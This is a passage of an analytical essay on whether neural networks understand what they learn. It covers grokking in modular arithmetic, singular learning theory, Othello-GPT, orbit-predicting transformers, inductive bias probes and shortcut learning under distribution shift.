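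The following year, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a trained network performs addition modulo 113. Freeborn trained a two-layer transformer on the same task with weight decay (the penalty on large parameters). It also fitted its training pairs quickly and generalized late.

### Adding by rotating

The trained network turns addition into rotation. It uses a few whole numbers *k*, called frequencies. For each one, let *w* = 2π*k*/113.

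1. The network represents each input *a* as a point on a circle at angle *wa*, by storing cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*).
2. It combines the two inputs with the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and a similar one for the sine. The result is the point at angle *w*(*a* + *b*). Complete turns make no difference to a position on a circle, so the network gets the remainder without dividing.
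3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.
4. It adds up the scores from all its frequencies.

For 110 + 5 with *k* = 1, the inputs are at 350.4 and 15.9 degrees, which add up to 366.4 degrees. This is the same position as 6.4 degrees, the angle for 2. The answer 2 scores 1, but 3 scores 0.998, so a tiny error could change the network's answer. With *k* = 40, 3 scores only −0.61, but 50 scores 0.998. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives the answer 2 a total of 2, while 3 gets 0.39 and 50 gets 0.11. The next-highest answers are then 5 and 112, at 1.91, and more frequencies would widen the gap.

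Nanda and colleagues found five main frequencies in the network they studied most closely. The weights that produce its 113 scores had only about ten independent directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the researchers replaced parts of the network with the exact trigonometric formulas, performance stayed the same or improved. This is strong evidence that the network uses the formulas, because formulas that merely correlated with its computation could not replace it.

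The number of frequencies a network uses varies with its type. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), transformers use three to eight, while simpler one-layer networks use about half the modulus, which would be 56 here. A network can therefore follow a general rule while using many frequencies.

### What a Fourier plot can show

Freeborn analyzed the scores that his network gave to each answer, rather than taking the network apart in this way. He used Fourier analysis, which breaks a table of numbers down into waves. The scores for one answer form a 113 × 113 table, and each wave has one frequency along *a* and another along *b*. If the scores depend only on *a* + *b*, the two frequencies must be equal, because any other wave would change when *a* rises by 1 and *b* falls by 1. Only 113 of the 12,769 possible waves meet this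 condition, and they lie along a diagonal in a plot of the two frequencies.

Freeborn found that the scores were concentrated on a small set of waves, and took this as further strong evidence that the network had internalized a model of modular addition. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because a completed lookup table that gives 1 to the right answer and 0 to every other also depends only on *a* + *b*, so all its waves lie on the diagonal. Even a table that stores only the 7,661 training answers, with zeros everywhere else, would have waves on the diagonal more than ten times as strong as typical waves off it. The network's accuracy on the held-back pairs rules out this partial table, but neither that accuracy nor the concentration of waves rules out the completed one.

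The completed table differs from the network of Nanda and colleagues in that it spreads its strength evenly over all 113 diagonal waves. But someone could also store a five-frequency network's scores in a table. The evidence about mechanism comes from replacing the network's internal parts.

A spread-out Fourier pattern does not prove memorization either. Networks trained on multiplication modulo 113 generalize, but ordinary Fourier analysis finds many frequencies in them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains that this analysis uses waves that don't suit multiplication. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. With waves suited to the exponents, the network's representation of its inputs needs only a few frequencies.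 Whether a network looks simple therefore depends on the language used to describe it, as is also true of description length.

### What changes before the jump

Training error is zero before and after grokking, and the ideal Bayesian posterior stays the same because the network sees no new data. Test error falls, but only late in training.

Internal measurements change before accuracy on new pairs does. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarizes the three stages that Nanda and colleagues identified. The network first memorizes its training pairs. The rotation mechanism then forms gradually, but leftover memorized answers interfere with it, so accuracy on new pairs stays poor. Finally, weight decay removes the memorized part and accuracy jumps. In Freeborn's terms, the network in the middle stage already contains much of an adequate model but cannot yet use it to derive the right answers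 to new pairs, so a high error rate at that point does not mean the network has learned nothing general.

However, Nanda and colleagues could design these measurements only because they had already worked out the final mechanism. They did not find it through statistical learning theory or Bayesian probability.

### Free energy

Singular learning theory offers a measure that requires no knowledge of the mechanism. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it as a Bayesian theory for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function, as they do in neural networks. It compares regions of parameter settings by their free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the region gives to the data, weighted by the prior. For *n* training examples,

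*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* ln *n*,

where *L* is the average training loss at the best point in the region. Regions with lower free energy have more posterior probability, and a difference of 10 makes one region about 22,000 times as probable as another.

The local learning coefficient, *λ*, measures how precisely the parameters must be set. The volume of settings whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum shrinks roughly as *ε* to the power *λ*. With two parameters, *x* and *y*, and a loss of *x*² + *y*², these settings fill a disc of area π*ε*, so *λ* is 1. If the loss is just *x*², so that *y* makes no difference, they fill a strip of width 2√*ε*, and *λ* is 1/2. A region with a lower *λ* is simpler in the sense that more of its parameter settings work almost equally well.

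Suppose a memorizing solution has no training loss and a *λ* of 60, while a simpler solution has a *λ* of 30 but fits less well. The result depends on how the simpler solution's loss grows:

| Training examples | *F*, memorizing solution | *F*, simpler solution with a fixed total loss of 200 | *F*, simpler solution with a loss of 0.1 per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 276 | 338 | 148 |
| 7,661 | 537 | 468 | 1,034 |

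If the total loss stays at 200, the memorizing solution is more probable with 100 examples, but the simpler one takes over at about 800. If the simpler solution loses 0.1 on every example, the order is reversed, and the better-fitting solution takes over at about 2,300 examples. The formula therefore doesn't favour simplicity in all circumstances. More data favour the simpler solution only if its average disadvantage in fit shrinks fast enough. (The example keeps *λ* fixed. In practice, a network that stored more examples would probably need more precise parameters, which would count further against memorizing.)

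Grokking happens with a fixed set of examples, so *n* does not change and growth in ln *n* cannot cause the jump. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), the free energy indicates which solution is more probable given the data, while the training process determines when, if ever, the network reaches it. Noisy gradient descent can behave roughly like sampling from the posterior, which is a reason to expect it to drift toward regions of low free energy, but the free energy formula does not predict how long this takes.

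### Measuring λ during training

Researchers usually have to estimate *λ* by adding noise to a trained network's parameters and recording how much the loss rises. The estimate depends on the procedure's settings. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), for example, chose them by grid search for a network trained on addition modulo 53.

Cullen and colleagues studied the same task in a two-layer network, averaging over 100 random starts. After the network had fitted its training pairs, the estimated *λ* rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on new pairs increased sharply. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a Bayesian quantity can detect the change from memorizing to a rule, because the estimate used only the training data, with no held-out pairs and no information about rotations.

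Their theoretical explanation is less secure. For the network in this experiment, which had 1,024 hidden units, their formula for the memorizing stage gives a *λ* of at most about 27,000, while their general formula for the later, generalizing stage gives about 81,000. Under the theory, the generalizing solution should have the lower *λ*. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network can have a lower *λ* than the general formula gives, for instance if many of its units duplicate one another. But then the claim that the generalizing solution is simpler depends on the measured curves, not the formulas.

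The final *λ* also increased in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width learned the task. A fixed rule takes no longer to describe in a wide network than in a narrow one, so we cannot compare two networks' understanding by comparing their *λ*. A fall in *λ* within one training run is more informative.

### Freeborn's conditionality thesis

Freeborn argues that networks become fragmented because patchwork solutions are available, found early and stable, and he uses grokking to support this explanation. His conditionality thesis is that a unified solution generally requires something to counteract these tendencies. In modular addition, he identifies two conditions, weight decay and a simple rule that the network could represent. He more tentatively suggests a third, that giving each number its own symbol preserved the structure of the task.

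His claim that a network without weight decay stays in the memorizing stage indefinitely is too strong. He cites Power and colleagues, but their appendix shows that they trained the network in their main example without weight decay, and it still generalized. They did find that weight decay helped a great deal, more than halving the data needed compared with most other methods they tried.

Later research explains why networks without weight decay often seem stuck. Training normally uses a function called softmax to convert scores into probabilities, and the loss keeps falling as the right answer's probability approaches 1. Training therefore keeps changing the network even after every training answer is correct. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found that the main change at this stage is an increase in the scale of the network's scores.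 Eventually the right answer's score is so far ahead that 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1. The computed loss becomes zero, the signal to raise the right answer's score disappears, and learning stops.

They tested this explanation by training a network on 40 percent of the pairs modulo 113. With ordinary softmax and no weight decay, the network did no better than chance on new pairs. When they replaced softmax with a function less prone to rounding errors, the network generalized, still without weight decay. Its parameters grew considerably in the process, so generalization did not depend on shrinking them.

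In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) kept softmax and corrected the arithmetic. On the task *a*² + *b*² modulo 97 without weight decay, the uncorrected network reached 61 percent accuracy on new pairs, then dropped to 23 percent when it hit the rounding limit. The corrected network reached 85 percent. The same rounding error explains the "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss that other researchers had linked to grokking. Freeborn's network had two sharp spikes, near steps 22,000 and 42,000, which he attributes to slingshots. If he is right, the spikes may reflect computer arithmetic more than learning.

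Freeborn could answer that ordinary training still put some pressure toward simplicity on these networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* offers some support for this. It cites a proof that a solution of this kind maximizes the margin, the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the others, and separate work connecting larger margins to grokking. But Freeborn describes the necessary pressure as coming from outside the basic training objective. If he also counts pressure from the objective itself, his thesis becomes hard to test, because any network that generalized could be said to have had enough pressure. He would need to specify the pressure, and how to measure it, before seeing the result.

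Whether a network first settles into a patchwork of memorized answers also depends partly on the size of its initial parameters. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) changed only that size and kept the data, network design and regularization the same. Small initial values led to steady learning, and large ones led to grokking.

The condition about simple rules also needs qualifying, since a rule has to be simple for the particular network and training procedure. Power and colleagues found that their network did not generalize on *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97 within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95 percent of the table. That formula is short, so a domain can have a rule that is simple on paper but that a network doesn't find. The 100,000-step limit may have been too low, though, since their main example took nearly ten times as long.

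Prieto and colleagues' results also count against the suggestion about symbols. They replaced the separate symbol for each number with a random string of 14 binary digits, which preserves less of the structure because unrelated numbers share some digits. The network then generalized without weight decay, and accuracy on training and new pairs rose together. They think this happened because the shorter strings made the training pairs harder to memorize.

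### From clock arithmetic to large models

Freeborn compares modular addition to a model organism, which biologists study because it makes a process easy to observe, not because it is typical. Modular addition is worth studying for the same reason. The experiments show that a network can reorganize itself after fitting all its training data, and that an internal model can start to form before test error falls. Researchers can look for both effects in larger networks.

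The timing probably carries over less well. *Omnigrok* (2022) reported grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and required a somewhat unusual set-up. Large language models are often trained on far more text than they can memorize, so they may never reach the long stage of perfect fit to the training data in which grokking occurs. Barron and colleagues note that the extreme scores behind the rounding errors are uncommon in ordinary large-scale training. Simon and colleagues expect that a theory suited to realistic networks will fail in many small, handcrafted cases, so a theory's failure in such a case may not mean that it fails for realistic networks.

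Freeborn contrasts the network that learned only addition with the language models that relied on a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic. He attributes the difference to the language models' lack of pressure to simplify arithmetic in particular, and to the way they split numbers into pieces. But the language models also differed from that network in size, data and training objective, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. A better test would be to train language models that differ only in how much arithmetic they see or in how numbers are written, and then examine their mechanisms.

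## Same predictions, different internal structure

Two language models could give the same answer to every sum and still calculate the answers differently. This difference matters only if understanding depends on how a system computes a function, not just on which function it computes. In the simplest case, one system calculates sums modulo 113 and another looks them up in a table with the correct entry for all 12,769 pairs of numbers.

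### A table with every answer

The table has the same true risk as the rule *a* + *b*, and it would also give the same probabilities as a trained network if it stored the network's scores. Mingard and colleagues calculated a function's complexity from its list of outputs, so the table and the rule are equally complex by their measure. The only remaining difference is the length of the implementation, which is about 87,000 bits for the table and about 500 for the rule. The compression view can therefore distinguish them only if it measures the system as built, rather than the shortest program that would give the same answers.

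In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine to argue that we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system is intelligent. Suppose programmers list every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. The machine finds a conversation on the list that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought that the only intelligence involved was the programmers'. If he is right, intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its responses. Freeborn mentions that sceptics now call language models "blockheads".

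Block's argument is about the concept of intelligence, so it only requires that the machine be possible in principle. The common objection that nobody could build it therefore doesn't refute the argument. Even if each of 100 exchanges could continue in only ten sensible ways, the list would need 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

A complete lookup table for clock arithmetic takes up about 11 kilobytes, so correct answers alone cannot rule out that a network is using one. In a rich domain, a complete table would be too large to store, so a system that keeps answering new questions correctly cannot be using one. But it could be using thousands of narrow rules, each covering a small part of the domain, and a large network has room for those.

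### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw practically the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can also draw each internal unit's activation as a picture to see how the network builds up the skull.

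The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing one or more parents from 15 images at a time. The software altered the networks behind the chosen images to produce the next generation. Kumar's team rewrote the skull network as a standard layered network that performs the same computation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layered design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull.

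The two networks are very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network has no symmetric patterns until its output layer. Its internal pictures form a patchwork, and many of them look nothing like a skull. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a butterfly from Picbreeder, where the trained network's internal patterns lack the symmetry of the wings.

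Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing certain weights widened the mouth or closed an eye, and the picture usually remained a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture without apparent meaning. They call the bred network's representation unified and factored, because it represents each regularity once and keeps independent features separate, and the trained network's fractured and entangled.

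Kumar's team tested whether the trained network is just as orderly as the bred one but spreads its order across many units, so that looking at single units hides it. Ordinary Fourier analysis similarly hides the order in a network that does modular multiplication. The team recombined the units' activations into a different set of directions and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganized, and the bred one still changed in meaningful ways.

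The comparison is less convincing as evidence about how networks usually learn, partly because it covers only three pictures in depth. Picbreeder's users chose images they found interesting over many generations. People tend to like symmetry, and symmetric images appeared among the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. The other network was trained only to copy a single picture, which didn't require it to reuse anything. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether a network trained on a vast number of skulls would discover that skulls are symmetric. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds well-organized solutions to problems of this kind if the network's depth and connections fall within a narrow range. The skull experiment therefore shows that networks computing the same function can have very different internal structures,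 but not how common each kind of structure is.

The difference is irrelevant to drawing this skull. Kumar's team think it matters for what a network can learn next, because a network that represents symmetry once can change both sides of a face together. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) claims more specifically that networks with the organized kind of structure are less likely to lose old abilities when they are trained on something new.

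The skulls also raise a problem for the compression view, because a shorter network could be less well organized. The bred network is better organized and also seems to have the shorter description, since it has only 24 distinct internal patterns, far fewer than the trained one. But Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest possible network for drawing this skull might have no weight that controls the width of the mouth, because the mouth has only one width in the picture.

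### The board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers can look at every unit of a small picture network, but they have to test larger networks indirectly. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts the next move in the board game Othello. Players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board, but the training data contained only lists of moves, with no rules and no pictures of the board. According to Freeborn, the network still predicted legal moves in new games when the researchers left large parts of the tree of possible games out of its training data.

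Li's team then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. The best probes were wrong on about 2 percent of squares. Similar probes failed on a network with random weights, so training the network must have made the board easier to read.

The network might not use the information that the probes read. Because the list of moves determines the board, a sufficiently powerful probe could even compute the board itself from any activations that preserve the moves. Li's team therefore also changed the activations until the probe read a slightly different board, while keeping the list of moves the same. Othello-GPT's predictions shifted toward moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board.

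The intervention is evidence that the network's predictions depend on an internal model of the board, which is a stronger claim than the probe supports. Freeborn's derivation condition requires this dependence, and he concludes that Othello-GPT systematically understands the state of the board.

The intervention does not show how the network computes the state of the board. Kumar and colleagues report that a 2024 analysis found Othello-GPT relied on many narrow rules, including one that applies only if the last move was at A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. A person would use the same rule for flipping discs anywhere on the board. Othello-GPT can therefore have a real internal model of the board and still compute it from these narrow rules.

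How orderly the model's internal structure looks also depends on how researchers describe the board. Li's team needed nonlinear probes to detect whether a square held a black or white disc. Neel Nanda later found that much simpler linear probes work well if they detect whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

Nikankin and colleagues found a similar patchwork, a "bag of heuristics", in language models doing arithmetic. The models had neither memorized the sums nor learned a general method. Kumar and colleagues cite a related study of the language model Claude adding 36 and 59. Part of the calculation used a rough rule that about 40 plus about 50 is about 92. This estimate is enough if another rule supplies the last digit, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

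Enough heuristics of this kind could give the right answer to every sum within some range, and so have the same error rate there as ordinary column addition. Freeborn thinks such a model partially understands arithmetic, because it has found real patterns that do not fully generalize. He also notes that Nikankin's team analyzed only numbers the models represent as single symbols, so their results may not apply to the methods models use for longer numbers.

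A model's mistakes can sometimes reveal that it relies on a patchwork of separate methods, even if no one examines its internal structure. Kumar's team found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up a list of pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got a similar list of chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three, though three trials of each question are very few. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned a single method of adding, or enough separate methods to cover both cases.

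### Two models of the orbit of Mars

Freeborn's planetary example shows how much a model's structure can affect what it tracks. He fitted two systems to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first learns two smooth curves that give the planet's longitude and latitude in the sky on a given date. The second learns a few numbers that describe an orbit, including its period, orientation and eccentricity (how elongated the ellipse is). It then uses fixed geometry to calculate where Mars would appear from the moving Earth.

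The second system learned an eccentricity of about 0.096 and a period of about 687.05 days. The modern values are about 0.093 and 687 days. Nothing in the first system corresponds to either quantity, even on dates where it gives the right position. Freeborn still gives the first system some credit for tracking real regularities, including the loops in which Mars appears to move backwards.

That credit is doubtful. His main data are 12 oppositions, the times when Mars is opposite the Sun. Mars appears to loop backwards around each opposition, but the data include only one point from each loop, and one point cannot show a change of direction. He has only ten other dates. The two systems therefore probably make quite different predictions between the observations, which makes them a poor example of equal prediction with different structure.

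### Testing a network on a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters and no built-in geometry to predict orbits, using 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means an exact match with the data. The researchers then asked whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics.

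Vafa's team tested the network by training it a little further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. A network that already used forces to predict orbits should need few examples. They gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The program found five unrelated formulas on five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one of the masses. The program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

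A program that searches for formulas will return one for almost any set of numbers. The strange formulas therefore show that the network's force predictions followed no simple law, but not that the network contained five different theories of gravity.

Vafa and colleagues generalize this test into what they call an inductive bias probe. The assessor first specifies a mapping *φ* from each input to the state of the target system that matters. In Othello, *φ* takes a list of moves to the resulting board. The assessor then creates many small datasets *D* in which the right answer depends only on the state, trains the network further on each one, and records its new predictions *m*_*D*(*x*). For yes-or-no answers, the two basic measures are

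respecting state = *P*(*m*_*D*(*x*) = *m*_*D*(*x*′) | *φ*(*x*) = *φ*(*x*′)),

distinguishing state = *P*(*m*_*D*(*x*) ≠ *m*_*D*(*x*′) | *φ*(*x*) ≠ *φ*(*x*′)).

The first measure is high if the network treats inputs with the same state alike, and the second is high if it treats inputs with different states differently. A network that always gives the same answer scores perfectly on the first but fails the second.

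Two learners with the same true risk on modular addition can have very different true risks on the next task. In addition modulo 113, the state is the remainder. Suppose each of the 113 remainders gets a random label of 0 or 1, and two learners that both add perfectly are shown random pairs of numbers, each with the label of its sum's remainder. One learns a label for each remainder, so it gives (110, 5) and (111, 4) the same label, since both sums leave remainder 2. It needs about 600 pairs on average to see every remainder, and can then label all 12,769 pairs correctly. The other learns a label for each pair separately. After 600 pairs, it has seen less than 5 percent of the 12,769 and labels about 52 percent correctly, since it has to guess the rest.

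The results for Othello were mixed. Vafa and colleagues compared networks trained to predict moves with untrained networks of the same design, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For transformers, training barely changed the score for respecting the board, which stayed at about 0.70, and lowered the score for distinguishing boards from 0.84 to 0.62. For four other network designs, training raised the first score and lowered the second.

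This seems to conflict with the evidence for an internal board in Othello-GPT. Part of the explanation may be that different boards can allow exactly the same next moves. When Vafa's team trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced one with some wrong squares but the right legal moves. Their networks also tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike on new tasks. A network could pass Li's team's test, which was whether an internal board affects the choice of the next move, and still fail Vafa's team's test, which was whether the network relies on the whole board when it learns a new task.

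### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, suggests that the network failed to learn Newtonian mechanics for specific reasons. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more related than distant ones. Training only partly corrected this, and a circular orbit appeared in the network's internal map as four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such a map.

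Liu's team replaced the symbols with continuous coordinates. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and trained linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity inside it:

| Past positions available | *R*² for force | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
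|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given a long history of positions, the network seemed to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done, but given only two, it seemed to calculate a force, as Newton would. The same type of network can therefore learn either model, depending on how many positions it is given, even though that number carries no information about gravity.

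The force result is less surprising than it sounds. If a time step Δ*t* is short, the laws of motion give approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

To predict the next position accurately, a network restricted to the current and previous positions must calculate something equivalent to acceleration, which here is force per unit of mass. Liu's team also relied on probes, so their evidence that the quantities are present is clearer than their evidence that the network uses them.

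The Keplerian network, which had the longer history, made better predictions because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. It therefore has lower test error than the Newtonian network, even though Freeborn ranks Newton's understanding above Kepler's. Liu and colleagues go further and say the Keplerian network effectively memorizes its training data. This is too harsh, since a few numbers that describe an ellipse are a compact model of a real regularity. They also speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations.

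### Probability over parameters

A Bayesian could assign probabilities to parameter settings instead of functions, which would distinguish the two skull networks because their parameters differ. But ordinary data cannot change the odds between settings that compute the same function, just as they cannot change the odds between the completed table and the rule. Any preference for the organized network therefore has to come from the prior.

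Two networks can also have different parameters but work in essentially the same way. Suppose a unit keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and its one incoming and one outgoing weight both equal 1. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged, and the network performs essentially the same steps. But under a standard normal prior on each weight, the new setting has a probability density about 2 × 10²¹ times lower. Probability theory does not determine which parameter settings count as the same mechanism, so someone must decide that first.

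*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) suggests one way to decide which representations to treat as equivalent. If we group representations that give the same ordinary outputs, the groups are large and include both fractured and well-organized networks. If we also require the representations to predict the same effects of interventions, the groups are smaller, and networks that shared a group can fall into different ones. A Bayesian could assign probabilities to these smaller groups, but the extra distinctions come from a theory of causes and interventions.

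Another option is to measure the region around a parameter setting, as singular learning theory does with *λ*, which depends on how much the loss rises when the weights change. This would register some differences between the skull networks, but it would miss the most important one, which is whether changing a weight alters the skull coherently, such as by widening its mouth, or scrambles it. Both results count as errors because neither matches the target picture. Kumar's team saw the difference because they looked at what kind of change each weight produced.

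### Inductive bias as a statistical measure

The inductive bias probe provides a better reply. It uses only a distribution over datasets, a learning procedure and the resulting predictions, which are all ordinary statistical concepts. The assessor must supply *φ*, which describes the task without specifying in advance which network understands it. Statistical terms can therefore distinguish some learners that compute the same function, if we treat each one as a starting point for further learning. There is also some evidence that the difference matters in practice. Vafa and colleagues found that networks that scored better on the probe for Othello did better on new tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which player has more discs.

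However, the probe measures a network together with a training procedure, which limits what it can show about mechanism. Suppose someone attaches a simple learner to the completed addition table. For each pair, the learner looks up the stored remainder and learns a label for it. This combination would do as well as the rule on the labelling task, although it still adds by looking up a row. The test can therefore show that a system has the remainder available for reuse, but not how the system obtains it.

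The choice of *φ* can also be too narrow. Liu's Keplerian network may extrapolate using ellipses, and a method that tests only for Newton's masses, positions and velocities could give it a low score even though it represents a real property of the orbits.

Someone who thinks only the function matters can accept all of this by including a system's responses to further training in its function. Block's argument would then apply again, because a larger table could in principle list the right response to every possible dataset. But there are 2¹¹³, or about 10³⁴, ways to label the 113 remainders, so nobody could build that table even for clock arithmetic. Success on many new labellings is therefore much better evidence of reusable internal structure than success at addition alone.

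## Whether success on one data distribution is enough

One way to find out what a network relies on is to give it a new task, as the inductive bias probe does. Another is to keep the task and change where the cases come from. The standard guarantees of statistical learning theory cover only new cases from the training distribution, whereas Freeborn's robustness test also covers changes to irrelevant features that stayed constant during training.

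### Cows on sand

Suppose half the photographs in a collection show cows and half show camels. In 95 percent of the cow pictures the animal stands on grass, and in 95 percent of the camel pictures it stands on sand. One classifier uses only the ground and is wrong 5 percent of the time. Another uses only the animal and is wrong 10 percent of the time, whatever the ground, because many of the animals are small or partly hidden.

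A second collection reverses the pattern, with 95 percent of the cows on sand and 95 percent of the camels on grass. The ground classifier is now wrong 95 percent of the time, and the animal classifier is still wrong 10 percent of the time.

This doesn't contradict any theorem. If researchers had tested the ground classifier on 2,000 new photographs from the first source, they would have correctly estimated its true risk there to within about one percentage point. An ideal Bayesian who knew the first distribution exactly would fail in the same way. When the ground favours a cow by 19 to 1 and the animal's shape favours a camel by 9 to 1, the combined odds are about 2.1 to 1 for a cow, so the Bayesian always gives the answer that the ground suggests, even with both cues available.

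Low risk does give some protection. If no case is more than *c* times as probable in the new distribution as in the old one, then

*R*_new(*h*) ≤ *c* × *R*_old(*h*).

Cows on sand are 19 times as common in the second collection, and 19 × 5 percent is 95 percent, so the ground classifier's error is as high as the inequality allows. Smaller changes in the data raise its error less. In a mixture of the two collections, the animal classifier is better only if more than about 5.6 percent of the photographs come from the second. If the first collection had no cows on sand, *c* would be infinite and the inequality would put no limit on the error.

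The problem arises in domains too large to test completely. It cannot arise for a network that adds all 12,769 pairs correctly modulo 113, because that network has zero risk under every distribution over those pairs.

### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A learner could sort new pictures with this arrangement by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on such pictures but did no better than chance when position no longer indicated the shape. No test that kept the original arrangement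 could have revealed that it was using position.

A convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across an image, could not have used this shortcut. An inductive bias can therefore rule out a shortcut that the data allow, but only if the designer has picked a suitable bias.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scans, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. Rats in one maze took a shortcut too, since they seemed to distinguish very similar colours but were smelling the paint.

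Collecting more data from the same sources does not remove a shortcut, because the new data contain the same misleading pattern. These examples show that a network can pass every test from its training source for the wrong reason, but the networks are much older than current systems, so the examples don't show how often current models do this.

### Clever Hans and his opposite

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Researchers use his name for networks that rely on features that stop working outside the training and test data. The philosopher Boge discusses a network that achieved superhuman scores at a pinball video game in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024). Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the network moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch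 without using the flippers, then nudged the virtual table so that the ball passed over the switch repeatedly. On a real pinball machine, a few strong nudges would end the turn.

Whether this is a failure depends on which system the network was meant to learn about. It had found a real regularity in the video game, whose software allowed the nudging, but it had learned little about pinball machines.

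Boge is more concerned about the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem. A network may rely on features that generalize well but that people have no concept of. He describes a 2018 experiment in which Chang and colleagues trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. In one version, the network did no better than guessing once they had adjusted the data so that the particle's mass no longer distinguished it. The network had apparently learned to infer the information about mass on its own. The physicists could run this check because they already had the concept of mass. If the network had used a quantity that nobody had thought of, they would not have known what to remove.

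Boge doubts that such networks have concepts. He thinks they have "functional concept proxies", internal structures that function as concepts in some tasks but fail in others. Freeborn's account doesn't require concepts, so a proxy that tracks a property throughout the intended domain could be enough for understanding. A network can therefore depart from the rule its designers intended and still understand the property.

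### Risk over several distributions

A defender of statistical learning theory can reply that nothing limits risk to a single distribution. For a set *𝒬* of distributions, the worst-case risk of a function is

*R*_𝒬(*h*) = the largest value of *R*_Q(*h*) for any *Q* in *𝒬*.

Distributionally robust optimization trains a learner to minimize the worst-case risk. If *𝒬* contains both collections of photographs, the ground classifier has a worst-case risk of 95 percent and the animal classifier 10 percent, so the theory now ranks them correctly. The bound for finite classes also applies to the worst-case risk of a function that makes no mistakes on *n* cases from each source, because a function that was bad on any one source would probably have made a mistake there.

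Another approach, invariant prediction, requires less advance knowledge. The learner receives data from several sources and keeps only the features that relate to the answer in the same way in all of them. Suppose the ground matches the animal in 95 percent of photographs from one country and 80 percent from another, while the animal's shape identifies it correctly in 90 percent of photographs from both. The learner would discard the ground, even though nobody had specified that it was irrelevant.

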